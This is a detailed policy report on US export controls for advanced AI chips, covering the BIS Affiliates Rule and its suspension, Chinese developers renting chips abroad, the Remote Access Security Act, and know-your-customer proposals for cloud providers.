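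Unlike most of the end-use rules for chips, the Affiliates Rule imposes strict liability. An exporter that ships to a covered company without a required licence breaks the law even if it did not know who owned the company, or had looked for a listed owner and found none. Its knowledge matters only when BIS sets the penalty.

A 50 percent rule removes part of what made lists attractive to banks, because officials still choose the listed party but everyone else has to trace what it owns. BIS acknowledged that the Consolidated Screening List would no longer show every foreign company that needs a licence under the Entity List. It also accepted that tracing ownership might take longer than checking names, especially when a listed party is privately held and publishes little.

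BIS answered that exporters should already be doing this work for OFAC, but that is only partly convincing. A company that screens for OFAC is looking for blocked owners, and many Entity List companies aren't blocked. The company can use the same methods and perhaps the same software, but it needs ownership records for additional corporate groups, many of them Chinese.

### How many companies does the rule cover?

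The available estimates come from companies that sell ownership data, which benefit from large numbers. Kharon counted 3,396 parties on the Entity List shortly before the rule came out. It expected the rule to add many thousands of subsidiaries in nearly 100 jurisdictions, almost none of which had ever appeared on a government list. Sayari's estimate was tens of thousands.

A third data company, WireScreen (2025), looked only at China and found more than 20,000 companies beneath roughly 1,300 listed parties, or about fifteen for each. That total includes companies that have closed or lost their registration. WireScreen also found that only about a third of the listed companies had any active subsidiary above the 50 percent line. The number of companies that could place an order is therefore smaller, though nobody seems to know by how much.

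BIS expected only 245 extra licence applications a year, which is few compared with tens of thousands of companies. Many of those companies probably buy nothing that would need a licence, and some exporters would presumably drop a customer rather than apply for a licence that officials are likely to refuse.

Names alone are a poor guide to these companies. Nothing in Harxon's name points to BDStar, so a seller would have to look up Harxon's shareholders to find the connection. Sayari gives a weaker example, Latamfiberhome, a cable company in Ecuador whose name it says gives no hint of a foreign parent. Fiberhome, a Chinese company that BIS listed in 2020 over surveillance in Xinjiang, owns 51 percent of Latamfiberhome, and an Ecuadorian firm owns the rest. Because the name contains "fiberhome", a loose name search could have found the link.

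### Ownership or control?

A 50 percent ownership threshold does not cover a company in which a listed party owns 49 percent and picks the board. OFAC and BIS both let sellers deal with such a company by default, but they advise caution. BIS treats a listed party's significant minority stake, or board members it shares with the company, as a red flag that calls for further checks.

Either agency can also list the company by name. Executive Order 13382, for example, lets officials list a company because a blocked party controls it. So in most American programmes, officials judge whether a listed party controls a company, and everyone else only has to check how much of it that party owns. Exceptions mentioned in OFAC's 2014 guidance include the Cuba and Sudan programmes, which could cover companies through control as well as ownership.

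The European Union and Britain extend asset freezes to companies that a listed person owns or controls, and they expect banks and companies to judge control themselves. Under EU guidance, signs of control include the power to appoint most of the board and the right to use the company's assets. Britain's Russia regulations are even broader, covering a company if it is reasonable to expect that the listed person could, by whatever means, get its affairs run as they wish.

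A listed businessman who reduces his stake in a company to 49 percent but keeps giving the orders would fall outside OFAC's rule but remain within the British one. The British test is otherwise narrower. It requires ownership of more than 50 percent, so an exact half isn't enough. British guidance also doesn't automatically add up the stakes of separate listed owners. If two of them held 30 percent each, the company could fall outside British sanctions while OFAC treated it as blocked, unless the two had agreed to act together or one of them controlled the company in some other way.

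It can be hard to tell how far a control test reaches. In October 2023, in a case about the Russian state-owned National Bank Trust, the English Court of Appeal suggested that the British wording might make Vladimir Putin, who is on the British list, the controller of every company in Russia. A month later, a High Court judge read the test more narrowly in a case about the oil trader Litasco, holding that it covers influence a listed person already has over a company, not influence they could acquire.

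No exporter could have settled that question from a share register. Ownership figures can be hard to get, but two sellers with the same figures will reach the same answer. They may disagree about who controls a company even when they have the same facts, and the more cautious seller will turn the customer away.

The drawback of this certainty is that owners know exactly how far they must sell down to escape the ownership test. BIS asked for comments on whether its threshold should be below 50 percent. A lower threshold would force owners to sell more, but it would also cover more companies whose listed shareholder has no real say, and an owner could still sell down to just below it.

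### Suspension in a trade deal

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. China had imposed export controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, and widened its rare earth restrictions in October. On October 30, President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, and the United States announced that it would pause the Affiliates Rule for a year. In return, China agreed to suspend its new rare earth controls for the same period.

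The pause took effect on November 10, 2025. The Skadden lawyers Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) point out in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that it applied to everyone. The subsidiaries of listed companies in Russia and elsewhere therefore benefited from a bargain with China.

BIS wrote the suspension so that the rule would return automatically in November 2026. In late September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would last two more months. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved the rule's return to January 10, 2027. BIS had still not considered the public comments on the rule, including any about the threshold, and left them for a later rulemaking.

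China has made similar short extensions. In late November it extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States until January 27, 2027, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The next day Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including 20 percent on China. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. According to the National Law Review article on ownership screening, the rule is likely to remain a bargaining tool whether or not it returns on time, which makes it hard for exporters to plan around.

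The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), tells exporters that their duty under Red Flag 29 continues during the suspension. This looks like a mistake, because Red Flag 29 is in part 732 of the regulations, and BIS's original suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended all of the rule's changes, including those to that part. Older red flags still apply, and so does OFAC's 50 percent rule.

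The suspension matters less for advanced AI chips than for other goods, because the headquarters test covers a Chinese developer's foreign subsidiaries even if BIS has not listed the parent.

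## What can a listing stop when computing power is rented?

An Entity List entry restricts only the supply of items, meaning goods, software and technology, no matter how many subsidiaries it covers. A developer that rents chips may never receive an item. For most of the history of cloud computing, BIS told providers that renting out computing power needed no export licence, so a listed developer could still rent the chips it was barred from buying.

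### Two letters about cloud computing

In October 2008 a company asked BIS how the EAR applied to cloud services. BIS (2009) replied with an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the rules to the facts a company describes. BIS reasoned that a provider of computing capacity does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The service was therefore not subject to the EAR, and the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

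According to the letter, sending the customer controlled software or unpublished manuals would still be an export. Americans would also still need a licence for any service they knew would directly assist certain missile programmes, or chemical or biological weapons. The letter warned that OFAC might also require a licence for services to certain destinations or persons.

BIS was already concerned about remote use by then. Some computers had left the United States under a licence exception that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, in person or remotely. BIS decided that this condition did not apply to a cloud service that spread work across many machines, if nobody could tell which customer was using which machine. That fairly described cloud computing in 2009, but it fits frontier training badly, because a large training run occupies thousands of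 linked chips for weeks and the provider knows which ones.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software, concluding that a foreign customer who uses a program on an American server without downloading it does not receive an export of it. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), this interpretation let the online software industry grow without treating each customer interaction as a possible export. The law firm adds that BIS never meant its opinions to be a complete set of rules for the cloud. Both letters came years before BIS's first controls on AI chips, in October 2022.

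### The Entity List and blocking compared

Suppose the United States lists an AI developer in Beijing that rents all its chips. The effect depends on which list the United States uses and where the company renting out the chips is.

| | US provider, data centre in Virginia | Malaysian provider, data centre in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List entry | Rental generally allowed | Rental generally allowed until November 2026; the developer's headquarters now matters more than the listing |
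| SDN blocking | Rental forbidden | Rental not directly forbidden if no American is involved, but risky for the provider |

If the developer is on the Entity List, the Virginia provider can see that it needs a licence to ship the developer a server. It can still rent the developer time on that server, because under the 2009 opinion the rental supplies no item. The remote access rule of November 2026 doesn't change this. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule covers exports to foreign data centres, and that chips installed in Virginia have never left the country.

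If OFAC blocks the developer instead, the Virginia provider has to close the account, stop the work and freeze any money the developer has paid in advance. Blocking covers services, so these duties apply even if nothing crosses a border.

The Malaysian provider bought its chips from an American seller. The Entity List entry could apply to that sale if the provider bought the chips on the developer's behalf. But if it bought them for general use and later took on the developer as a customer, the entry alone did not stop the rental.

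Blocking affects the Malaysian provider indirectly. OFAC often has no jurisdiction over a deal between two foreign companies, but dollar payments usually pass through an American bank, which would have to freeze them. The provider's American employees could not work on the contract. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) warns that Americans who support or facilitate some activities of remote-access businesses may need a licence from BIS or OFAC. The provider could also be added to the SDN List, since orders such as Executive Order 13382 let officials list anyone who gives a blocked party technological support. A provider that depends on American chips and dollar loans would probably drop the customer, while one that needs neither might keep the customer.

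Another way to use the Entity List against renting is to list the provider. A listed provider would struggle to buy more American chips or replace broken ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns in the remote access rule that the possible consequences for foreign companies involved in evasion include being added to the Entity List. But the provider's existing chips would keep running, and the developer could look for another provider.

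### AI developers on the Entity List

In October 2019, BIS put several Chinese AI companies, including SenseTime and the speech-recognition company iFlytek, on the Entity List over surveillance in Xinjiang. In March 2023, the Financial Times reported that iFlytek was renting access to NVIDIA's A100 chips, which by then NVIDIA could not sell to China without a US licence.

In January 2025 BIS listed Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, and several of its subsidiaries, accusing them of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. Zhipu said the listing would not substantially affect its business. It released new flagship models later that year and went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

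Zhipu might have grown faster without the listing, so its progress doesn't prove that the listing had no effect. The effect is hard to isolate because Chinese companies already couldn't buy the best chips without a licence. The listing added restrictions on less advanced goods and probably made some suppliers nervous, but it did not by itself ban Zhipu from renting computing power.

Blocking would be a stronger test of what a listing can stop, but the Treasury's December 2021 measure against SenseTime only stopped Americans from investing in its shares. It did not block the company's property or forbid services to it.

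### From names to headquarters

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped relying on lists of named parties to control advanced chips. Its rule that month applied the headquarters test to Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, which include China. The test covers every Chinese developer, including those founded after the rule was issued.

BIS repeated in 2026 that the test applies worldwide. Crowell's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) calls this an "entity-based" control and advises exporters to trace each customer's ultimate beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer. "D5" is the regulations' label for the arms-embargoed countries. The BIS guidance let genuine data centre operators keep using and servicing chips they already had, until further notice.

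The headquarters test made most listings of Chinese developers redundant for sales of the best chips, but its effect on rentals was unclear. It covered chips sent to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. As the National Law Review explains, BIS did not expressly say whether that included chips whose computing power a Chinese company would only rent, and many companies assumed the test didn't cover them.

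This allowed INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, to gain access to about 2,300 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in Jakarta. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, NVIDIA sold the chips to Aivres, an American company that builds servers, and the servers went to an Indonesian company. Lawyers considered the arrangement legal. Some people claimed that Aivres was partly owned by Inspur, a Chinese company that the United States had blacklisted, but Aivres does not disclose its ownership. Even the Affiliates Rule would not have covered Aivres, because it is an American company.

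The Jakarta company had 32 server racks, and the National Law Review puts the performance of one such rack at about 2.6 million TPP. Together, the racks come to about 83 million TPP, almost seven times the limit that BIS set for Chinese customers in November 2026.

Larger companies rented too. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on NVIDIA chips in Southeast Asia. It thought Chinese companies were probably also renting inside the United States, though much less is known about this. They may prefer other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on US soil.

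### The warning of May 2025

The Biden administration tried to deal with renting through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. At the same time, BIS issued guidance on training AI models.

In the guidance, BIS warned sellers that they might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if they knew that it would use them to train models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS gave a similar warning to Americans who support such training. It also told exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to the National Law Review.

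So a seller had to know who would be renting and what the model would be for. The model's purpose is very hard to establish before training, since a general-purpose model can answer questions from both a chemistry student and an intelligence officer. The warning gave sellers little reason to refuse a data centre whose Chinese customers said they were building a chatbot.

### Moonshot and the servers in Thailand

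Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Within days Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of breaking US export controls. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports his claim that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips, part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and had used GB300s in Thailand, probably for training. He also accused Moonshot of copying abilities from Anthropic's Fable model by training on Fable's answers. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

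Kratsios's accusation about chips had two parts. Acquiring the servers without a licence would have been illegal for a company headquartered in Beijing, but using GB300s in Thailand may have been legal. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* concluded that renting such chips was "apparently fair game" at the time.

It is also uncertain how much the Thai servers contributed to K3. The Next Web, relying on a Bloomberg report, later wrote that Moonshot had trained the model on a cluster of 20,000 NVIDIA chips supplied by Alibaba. Sources identified the chips as H200s, an older type. Alibaba denied that they were H200s but did not deny the deal. Both accounts of K3's training could be true if Moonshot used the Thai chips for part of the work or for other models.

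BIS opened a formal investigation into whether Chinese companies such as Moonshot were getting access to advanced American chips. The Information's *Nvidia Shares Are Priced For Everything To Go Wrong* reported that the Commerce Department could respond by putting Moonshot on the Entity List. This would have been an odd remedy, because the headquarters test already stopped Moonshot from buying Blackwells without a licence, and an Entity List entry would not have settled whether it could rent them.

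The accusation added to the pressure for a rule on renting, and BIS released one in November. That week Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The rule doesn't name Moonshot but covers it because of where it is headquartered. One abandoned contract is decent evidence that the rule changed behaviour quickly, though Moonshot may still find the same compute elsewhere.

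### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress had been trying to close the gap by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law under which BIS works. The House of Representatives passed a first bill in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a new version in April 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga argued for it in the House debate, saying "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22.

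The House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026) generally adds "remote access" wherever the 2018 law lets the government control exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The term covers a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction through a network from a different location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that this use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Negligent access is enough to meet the definition, but the bill does not lower the state of mind prosecutors must prove in a criminal case.

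The bill would not forbid any rental by itself. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation stresses in its *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) that the bill creates no new restrictions and only extends BIS's authority. BIS would still have to write rules on which items, customers and uses need a licence, and it could choose a headquarters test, a list of names or both.

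The House version covers any "foreign person", although Representative Michael Baumgartner told the House that it concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version in December 2025. It is limited to those four countries, with Hong Kong and Macau counted as part of China, and to items on the Commerce Control List. It also describes the uses it targets, such as training models that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

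In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, says the Senate version is too narrow in one respect. The bill covers only infrastructure as a service, in which the customer rents machines and runs its own software on them. Cloud companies also sell platforms as a service, in which the provider manages the machines and the customer supplies data and code. A developer could train a model either way, so if only the first needed a licence, a restricted developer could switch to the second and use the same chips. IAPS proposes also covering managed services that let customers develop, train, fine-tune or run an AI model.

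The House version also appears to cover a third kind of cloud service, finished software that customers use online. IAPS warns that this could let BIS control who may use American AI models, as well as who may rent chips. It doesn't see this as a reason to exclude such software, but wants Congress to set clear limits. The Commerce Department has already sent Anthropic a letter saying it needs a licence to supply two of its models to foreign nationals. The letter relied on rules about military intelligence, and IAPS finds it unclear whether those rules cover someone who uses a model without receiving a copy.

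In July 2026 Freshfields gave the bill a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defence legislation. The bill was still not law in mid-November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Can BIS regulate renting without the Act?

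BIS issued its remote access rule without waiting for Congress. Under the rule, whether chips need a licence depends partly on who will rent them. Lawyers dispute whether BIS had the power to issue all of the rule.

The argument against BIS's authority starts with the wording of the 2018 law, which lets the government control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items. Renting out a chip that stays in its rack does not seem to be any of these, and BIS gave much the same reason in 2009 for not controlling computing services. Senator McCormick said in support of his bill that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when a foreign developer trains models by remote access. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, used almost the same words. BIS had also lobbied for the bill, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the agency thought it needed a change in the law.

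The argument for BIS is that the rule controls chips, which are certainly items, and that export controls have long depended on how a buyer will use the goods. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". Months before BIS issued it, the Carnegie Endowment wrote that BIS could restrict foreign cloud providers by putting conditions on chip export licences, though BIS had rarely if ever done so.

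The 2009 letter also partly supports BIS. In it, BIS accepted that conditions on who could use an exported computer remotely still applied when the owner used it to provide a service outside the EAR. BIS dropped those conditions only where nobody could tell which machine a customer was using. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a Wiley article on the Legal 500 website, concludes that the new rule narrows the old position without entirely overturning it.

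BIS's case is stronger when a seller is about to ship chips and knows that a Chinese company will rent them, because there is an export to license. An export is harder to identify when a data centre in Malaysia signs a new Chinese customer for chips it has owned for two years. BIS treats this as an in-country transfer, arguing that the use of the chips has changed from permitted to forbidden. The EAR do define such a transfer as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country. Critics can answer that the operator is still the user and is still selling a service with the chips.

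WilmerHale raises a further problem with existing data centres. The rule directs anyone already supplying significant compute to companies covered by the headquarters test to get a licence within 90 days if they want to continue, but it doesn't identify the prohibition they would break by continuing without one.

The public statements on each side are weaker evidence than they look. McCormick and FDD Action were arguing for a bill, so they had a reason to describe the existing law as powerless. An agency may also ask Congress for clear authority even when it believes it already has some, if that authority is doubtful. The government also seems to have been divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale interprets as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether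 to issue the rule.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether earlier deals were legal. BIS now maintains that its October 2023 rule already required a licence to export chips for a data centre if a Chinese company would remotely use more than half of the data centre's compute. It says that companies in violation "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure". On this reading, some of the deals that lawyers had approved in Southeast Asia were illegal. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier data centres "contestable". They are also hard to reconcile with the May 2025 guidance, which warned about training AI models for Chinese companies when it would serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. If BIS already thought that a Chinese company could not be a data centre's main customer without a licence, it could have told exporters so in that guidance.

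Courts may not settle any of this soon. The 2018 law exempts BIS's export control decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies, so a company might have to break the rule and raise the question in its own defence. A provider that needs BIS's approval for its next shipment of chips has little reason to do that.

Even if BIS wins the argument, its theory applies only if the chips have gone abroad. The House bill's definition also covers a foreign customer's remote use of chips inside the United States. Without that law, a Chinese developer on the Entity List can generally still rent computing power from a data centre in Virginia, unless OFAC blocks the developer or the provider knows the work is for a prohibited weapons or military-intelligence use.

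## How would customer identity checks at cloud providers work?

A provider can apply a list or a headquarters test only if it knows who its customer is. Someone can open a cloud account with a company name, an email address and a credit card, and none of these shows who owns the company. Banks deal with the same problem through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and most proposals for cloud providers borrow from these checks.

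### The banks' model

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim (2023) start from the customer identity checks that American banks must perform, mainly under the Bank Secrecy Act and the PATRIOT Act of 2001. When a company opens an account, the bank records and verifies its identity. The bank also identifies the company's beneficial owners. Under the Treasury definition that Egan and Heim use, these are people who own at least 25 percent of the company or have substantial control over it.

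The bank then rates each customer's risk and checks the riskier ones more closely. It keeps monitoring accounts after they open, because later activity can be suspicious even if the customer's documents were valid, as when a corner shop starts receiving millions from abroad. The bank reports suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which regulates banks and conducts investigations.

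From 1972 to 1985, according to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties, and few banks complied. After the government imposed a $500,000 penalty on the Bank of Boston in 1985, reporting by banks rose sharply, and customers became more evasive. Egan and Heim conclude that regulators of cloud providers should be willing to impose serious penalties from the start.

The episode shows that a penalty can get companies to file reports, but not that the reports caught more criminals. The sum would also be small for a large cloud company today. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, estimated that renting the compute for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost $350 million or more.

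The rules for banks are still changing. Debevoise's *Treasury’s 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026) reports that US agencies proposed in 2026 to revise banks' anti-money-laundering duties, require identity checks by companies that issue payment stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value), and set up a whistleblower programme. Egan and Heim had already suggested rewards for whistleblowers at cloud providers.

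### A threshold counted in chip-hours

Banks check every customer. Egan and Heim wanted full checks only on customers who rent enough compute for frontier training, so their scheme begins with a threshold in total operations. A provider can estimate the total from its bills, because it charges for chips by the hour:

operations = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the work actually achieves. Suppose a company in Singapore asks a provider in Virginia for 12,000 H100s for 100 days, or 2,400 hours. At peak speed and 16-bit precision, the chips could perform:

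12,000 × 2,400 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations

At 40 percent utilisation, the rented chips would perform about 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If the threshold is 10²⁶, the customer crosses it at full utilisation but stays well below it at 40 percent. From the bill alone, the provider can calculate only the maximum number of operations the chips could have performed. The bill also covers everything the customer runs, and Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the training run itself.

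A cautious provider could use the ceiling anyway. A mistake would mean checking the identity of a customer who would have stayed under the threshold, which a company spending well over $100 million on chips can probably tolerate.

Egan and Heim first suggested a threshold at about the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Two months later, in a comment to BIS, they supported the 10²⁶ threshold that President Joe Biden had just adopted in an executive order. They wanted officials to keep revising the number. Officials might lower it because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute, or raise it if defences against misuse improve.

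The provider would have to finish its checks before the customer reached the threshold. Egan and Heim proposed warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and an end to access for any customer who reached it unchecked. They expected few customers to take providers by surprise. In 2023 a customer who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, so a sales team would know about a frontier-sized order months before the customer's usage reached the threshold. The most obvious way to evade the threshold is to split the work between accounts or providers, which is called structuring.

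### Documents, risk profiles and refusals

Above the threshold, the provider would collect the customer's proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, tax number and articles of association, along with the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. For key staff and beneficial owners it would also record aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of an official identity document. Egan and Heim thought companies would have most of this ready because their banks ask for it. The provider would check it against government registers. (They also hoped for help from a new federal register of company owners, which FinCEN narrowed in March 2025.)

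The customer would have to say roughly what it wants the compute for and, if it plans to rent the chips out again, to whom. The provider would then compare the customer with "high-risk" profiles written by the government. Egan and Heim suggest several possible warning signs:

- the customer is on the SDN List or the Entity List, or export controls bar it from buying advanced chips;
- it or its owners are based in a country of concern, or its board has significant ties to one;
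- it logs in from such a country, or sends large amounts of data there;
- nobody can tell where its money comes from;
- it wants far more compute than developers normally use for the most advanced models.

If a customer matched a profile, the provider would report the case to a new unit in the Commerce Department, which could order the provider to pause or stop the service. The customer would not lose access automatically. Some of the suggested signs are vague or broad. "Significant ties" is about as hard to judge as control of a company, and another sign, a director with a post at a research institution in a country of concern, would pick out many ordinary scientists. Such signs are easier to defend as grounds for a report than for a refusal, because a needless report does less harm, provided that someone reviews it.

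Egan and Heim also wanted BIS to change the EAR so that a provider would need a licence to rent compute above the threshold to a company on the Entity List. Without that change, the Virginia provider could identify a listed developer, report it and keep serving it.

### Can a government switch off rented chips?

In July 2023 a member of Congress introduced a bill to stop companies in China from using controlled chips remotely. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban of this kind because they thought renting gave the United States more control than selling. Once a chip has left the country, its owner can combine it with others, resell it or give it to the army, and the seller has no way to take it back. A cloud customer only gets to use the chip, and the provider can see how much they use and end their access at any time.

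Heim and Egan also argued that a ban would cost American cloud companies business and push Chinese developers to build their own capacity or rent elsewhere. They preferred to restrict companies on the Entity List and monitor the rest, collecting figures every six months on how much compute each region was renting. If a serious danger appeared, officials could quickly cut off a whole country.

A provider can cut off rented compute more easily than a seller can recover chips, but this control has limits. Ending access stops a training run, but the developer keeps any copies of the half-trained model saved elsewhere, and a developer who has already finished training loses nothing. Governments also depend on the provider to end access. American officials can order an American company to do so, but they may have to ask a foreign provider, or threaten to withhold its next chips. Egan and Heim recognised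 this and wanted other countries to adopt matching schemes, perhaps coordinated by a body like the FATF.

Their case for waiting also depended on a forecast that American developers would reach each new generation of models first and report safety test results to the government, as Biden's order required. Officials would then learn about a danger in time to widen the restrictions. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A restriction limited to the Entity List would also have missed Moonshot, which was apparently not on the list when the White House accused the company in July 2026. Under the scheme, an American provider could have reported Moonshot but would not have been required to refuse it service.

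### Keeping records, verifying and enforcing

Heim and Egan developed the idea with six other researchers the next year in *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). They compare cloud providers to airlines, which governments already require to keep passenger records, check identities and turn some people away. They argue that, as well as protecting customers' models from theft, a provider could do three jobs for a regulator.

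As a record keeper, the provider would store information such as names, payments, chip types and hours of use, most of which it already collects for billing and maintenance. Investigators could consult the records after an accident or a suspected violation. Heim and colleagues rate this as highly feasible.

A provider acting as a verifier must also test what the customer tells it. Some researchers think identity checks on the largest customers would probably work if providers were rigorous, but warn that customers can fake much of the information providers now collect. If a well-funded customer is hiding its identity, the provider might need to commission an intelligence report on the company and its owners, as banks do in difficult cases. The provider could also compare a customer's stated use with the amount and pattern of compute it consumes, although it can't normally look at the customer's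 code or data.

Enforcement is technically the easiest of the three, because providers control the machines and regularly close accounts. They could also use milder measures, such as slowing a customer down, giving it fewer chips or withholding a large cluster until it proves that it has notified the government. Heim and colleagues want to keep verification and enforcement separate, because the reason to cut off a customer may come from outside the provider. For example, an intelligence agency could discover that a customer works for a foreign army even though the customer passed the provider's checks.

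The scheme would cover American developers too, since a dangerous model could come from one of them. It would also have to cover companies that own their data centres. Google and Meta train models on their own chips, so there is no outside provider to check them. Heim and colleagues say such a company should not escape the rules by claiming it is not its own customer, but having a company keep records on itself is a weaker safeguard than having a supplier with separate interests keep them.

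### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

The US government first planned identity checks to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers for espionage, theft and attacks on infrastructure. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules making American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024). Commerce asked for ideas that September, according to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024). In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a requirement to report foreign customers' large training runs. On January 29, 2024, BIS published a proposal covering both the identity checks and the reporting.

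The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), reproduced in full in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require each American cloud provider to write a customer identification programme and certify it to Commerce every year. For every new account, the provider would have to determine whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were "U.S. persons". If they were, it would have no further duties for that account. If not, it would record their names and addresses, the means and source of payment, an email address, a telephone number and the IP addresses they log in from. It would have to verify their identities before opening the account and keep the records for two years after the account closed. A provider that could not form a "reasonable belief" about a customer's identity would need procedures for refusing, restricting or closing the account.

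Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, these checks have no threshold, so they would apply even to someone renting a single small server or using a free trial. Slack, Duffy and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick point out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the definition of cloud products would even cover services that deliver web content or look up domain names.

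Many foreign customers rent American computing power from local resellers. A provider would have to make sure that each foreign reseller ran its own identification programme, and give Commerce a copy of that programme within ten days if asked. If the provider learned that a reseller had not fixed a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

A provider would have to report to Commerce any deal with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. The report would be due within 15 days of the deal or of the provider learning about it. Commerce would define such models later (the initial threshold in Biden's order was 10²⁶ operations). The provider would identify the customer and its owners and describe the customer's security measures and any break-ins over the previous four years. It would also estimate the number of operations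 in the training run and give the start and end dates and the type of chip. In one of the proposal's examples, an American company invests in a foreign developer, partly in cloud credits, and has to report the deal if it has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train such a model.

But the provider would only have to report. The proposal would let the Secretary of Commerce ban or restrict accounts for a foreign person or a whole country, but only because of a record of malicious cyber activity on American cloud services. Heim and colleagues note that Commerce would have no explicit authority to stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model that the customer might later misuse. If the Secretary did impose a ban, providers would have 180 days to carry it out. A developer could complete a 100-day training run in that time, so the proposal would make little use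 of the ability to cut off access quickly, which Egan and Heim saw as the main advantage of renting compute.

It also left out foreign providers that aren't resellers. A Malaysian company renting out American chips that it owns would have had no duties under it, and Chinese developers were getting much of their rented compute from companies like this.

### What the cloud companies objected to

Comments closed on April 29, 2024, and most of the industry opposed the proposed rule. Amazon Web Services argued that it would drive customers to foreign providers or to their own, less secure machines (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Microsoft had called for KYC checks on AI developers the year before, but objected to "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements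 for cloud service providers*).

Several trade associations wrote in a joint letter, CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), that providers do not readily have information about how customers train or protect their models. They suggested limiting the training reports to countries of concern. One signatory, i2Coalition, also proposed in its own *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers be allowed to rely on what customers certify about their models.

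The associations also raised privacy concerns, warning that collecting so much data could damage foreign customers' trust in American providers, according to a summary of their letter by SIIA (2024), which represents software companies. They preferred an option already in the proposal, which would let Commerce exempt providers that ran good programmes for detecting and deterring abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, also saw promise in that option in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024), but it wanted Commerce to set minimum standards for such programmes and to give providers a fair process before revoking an exemption.

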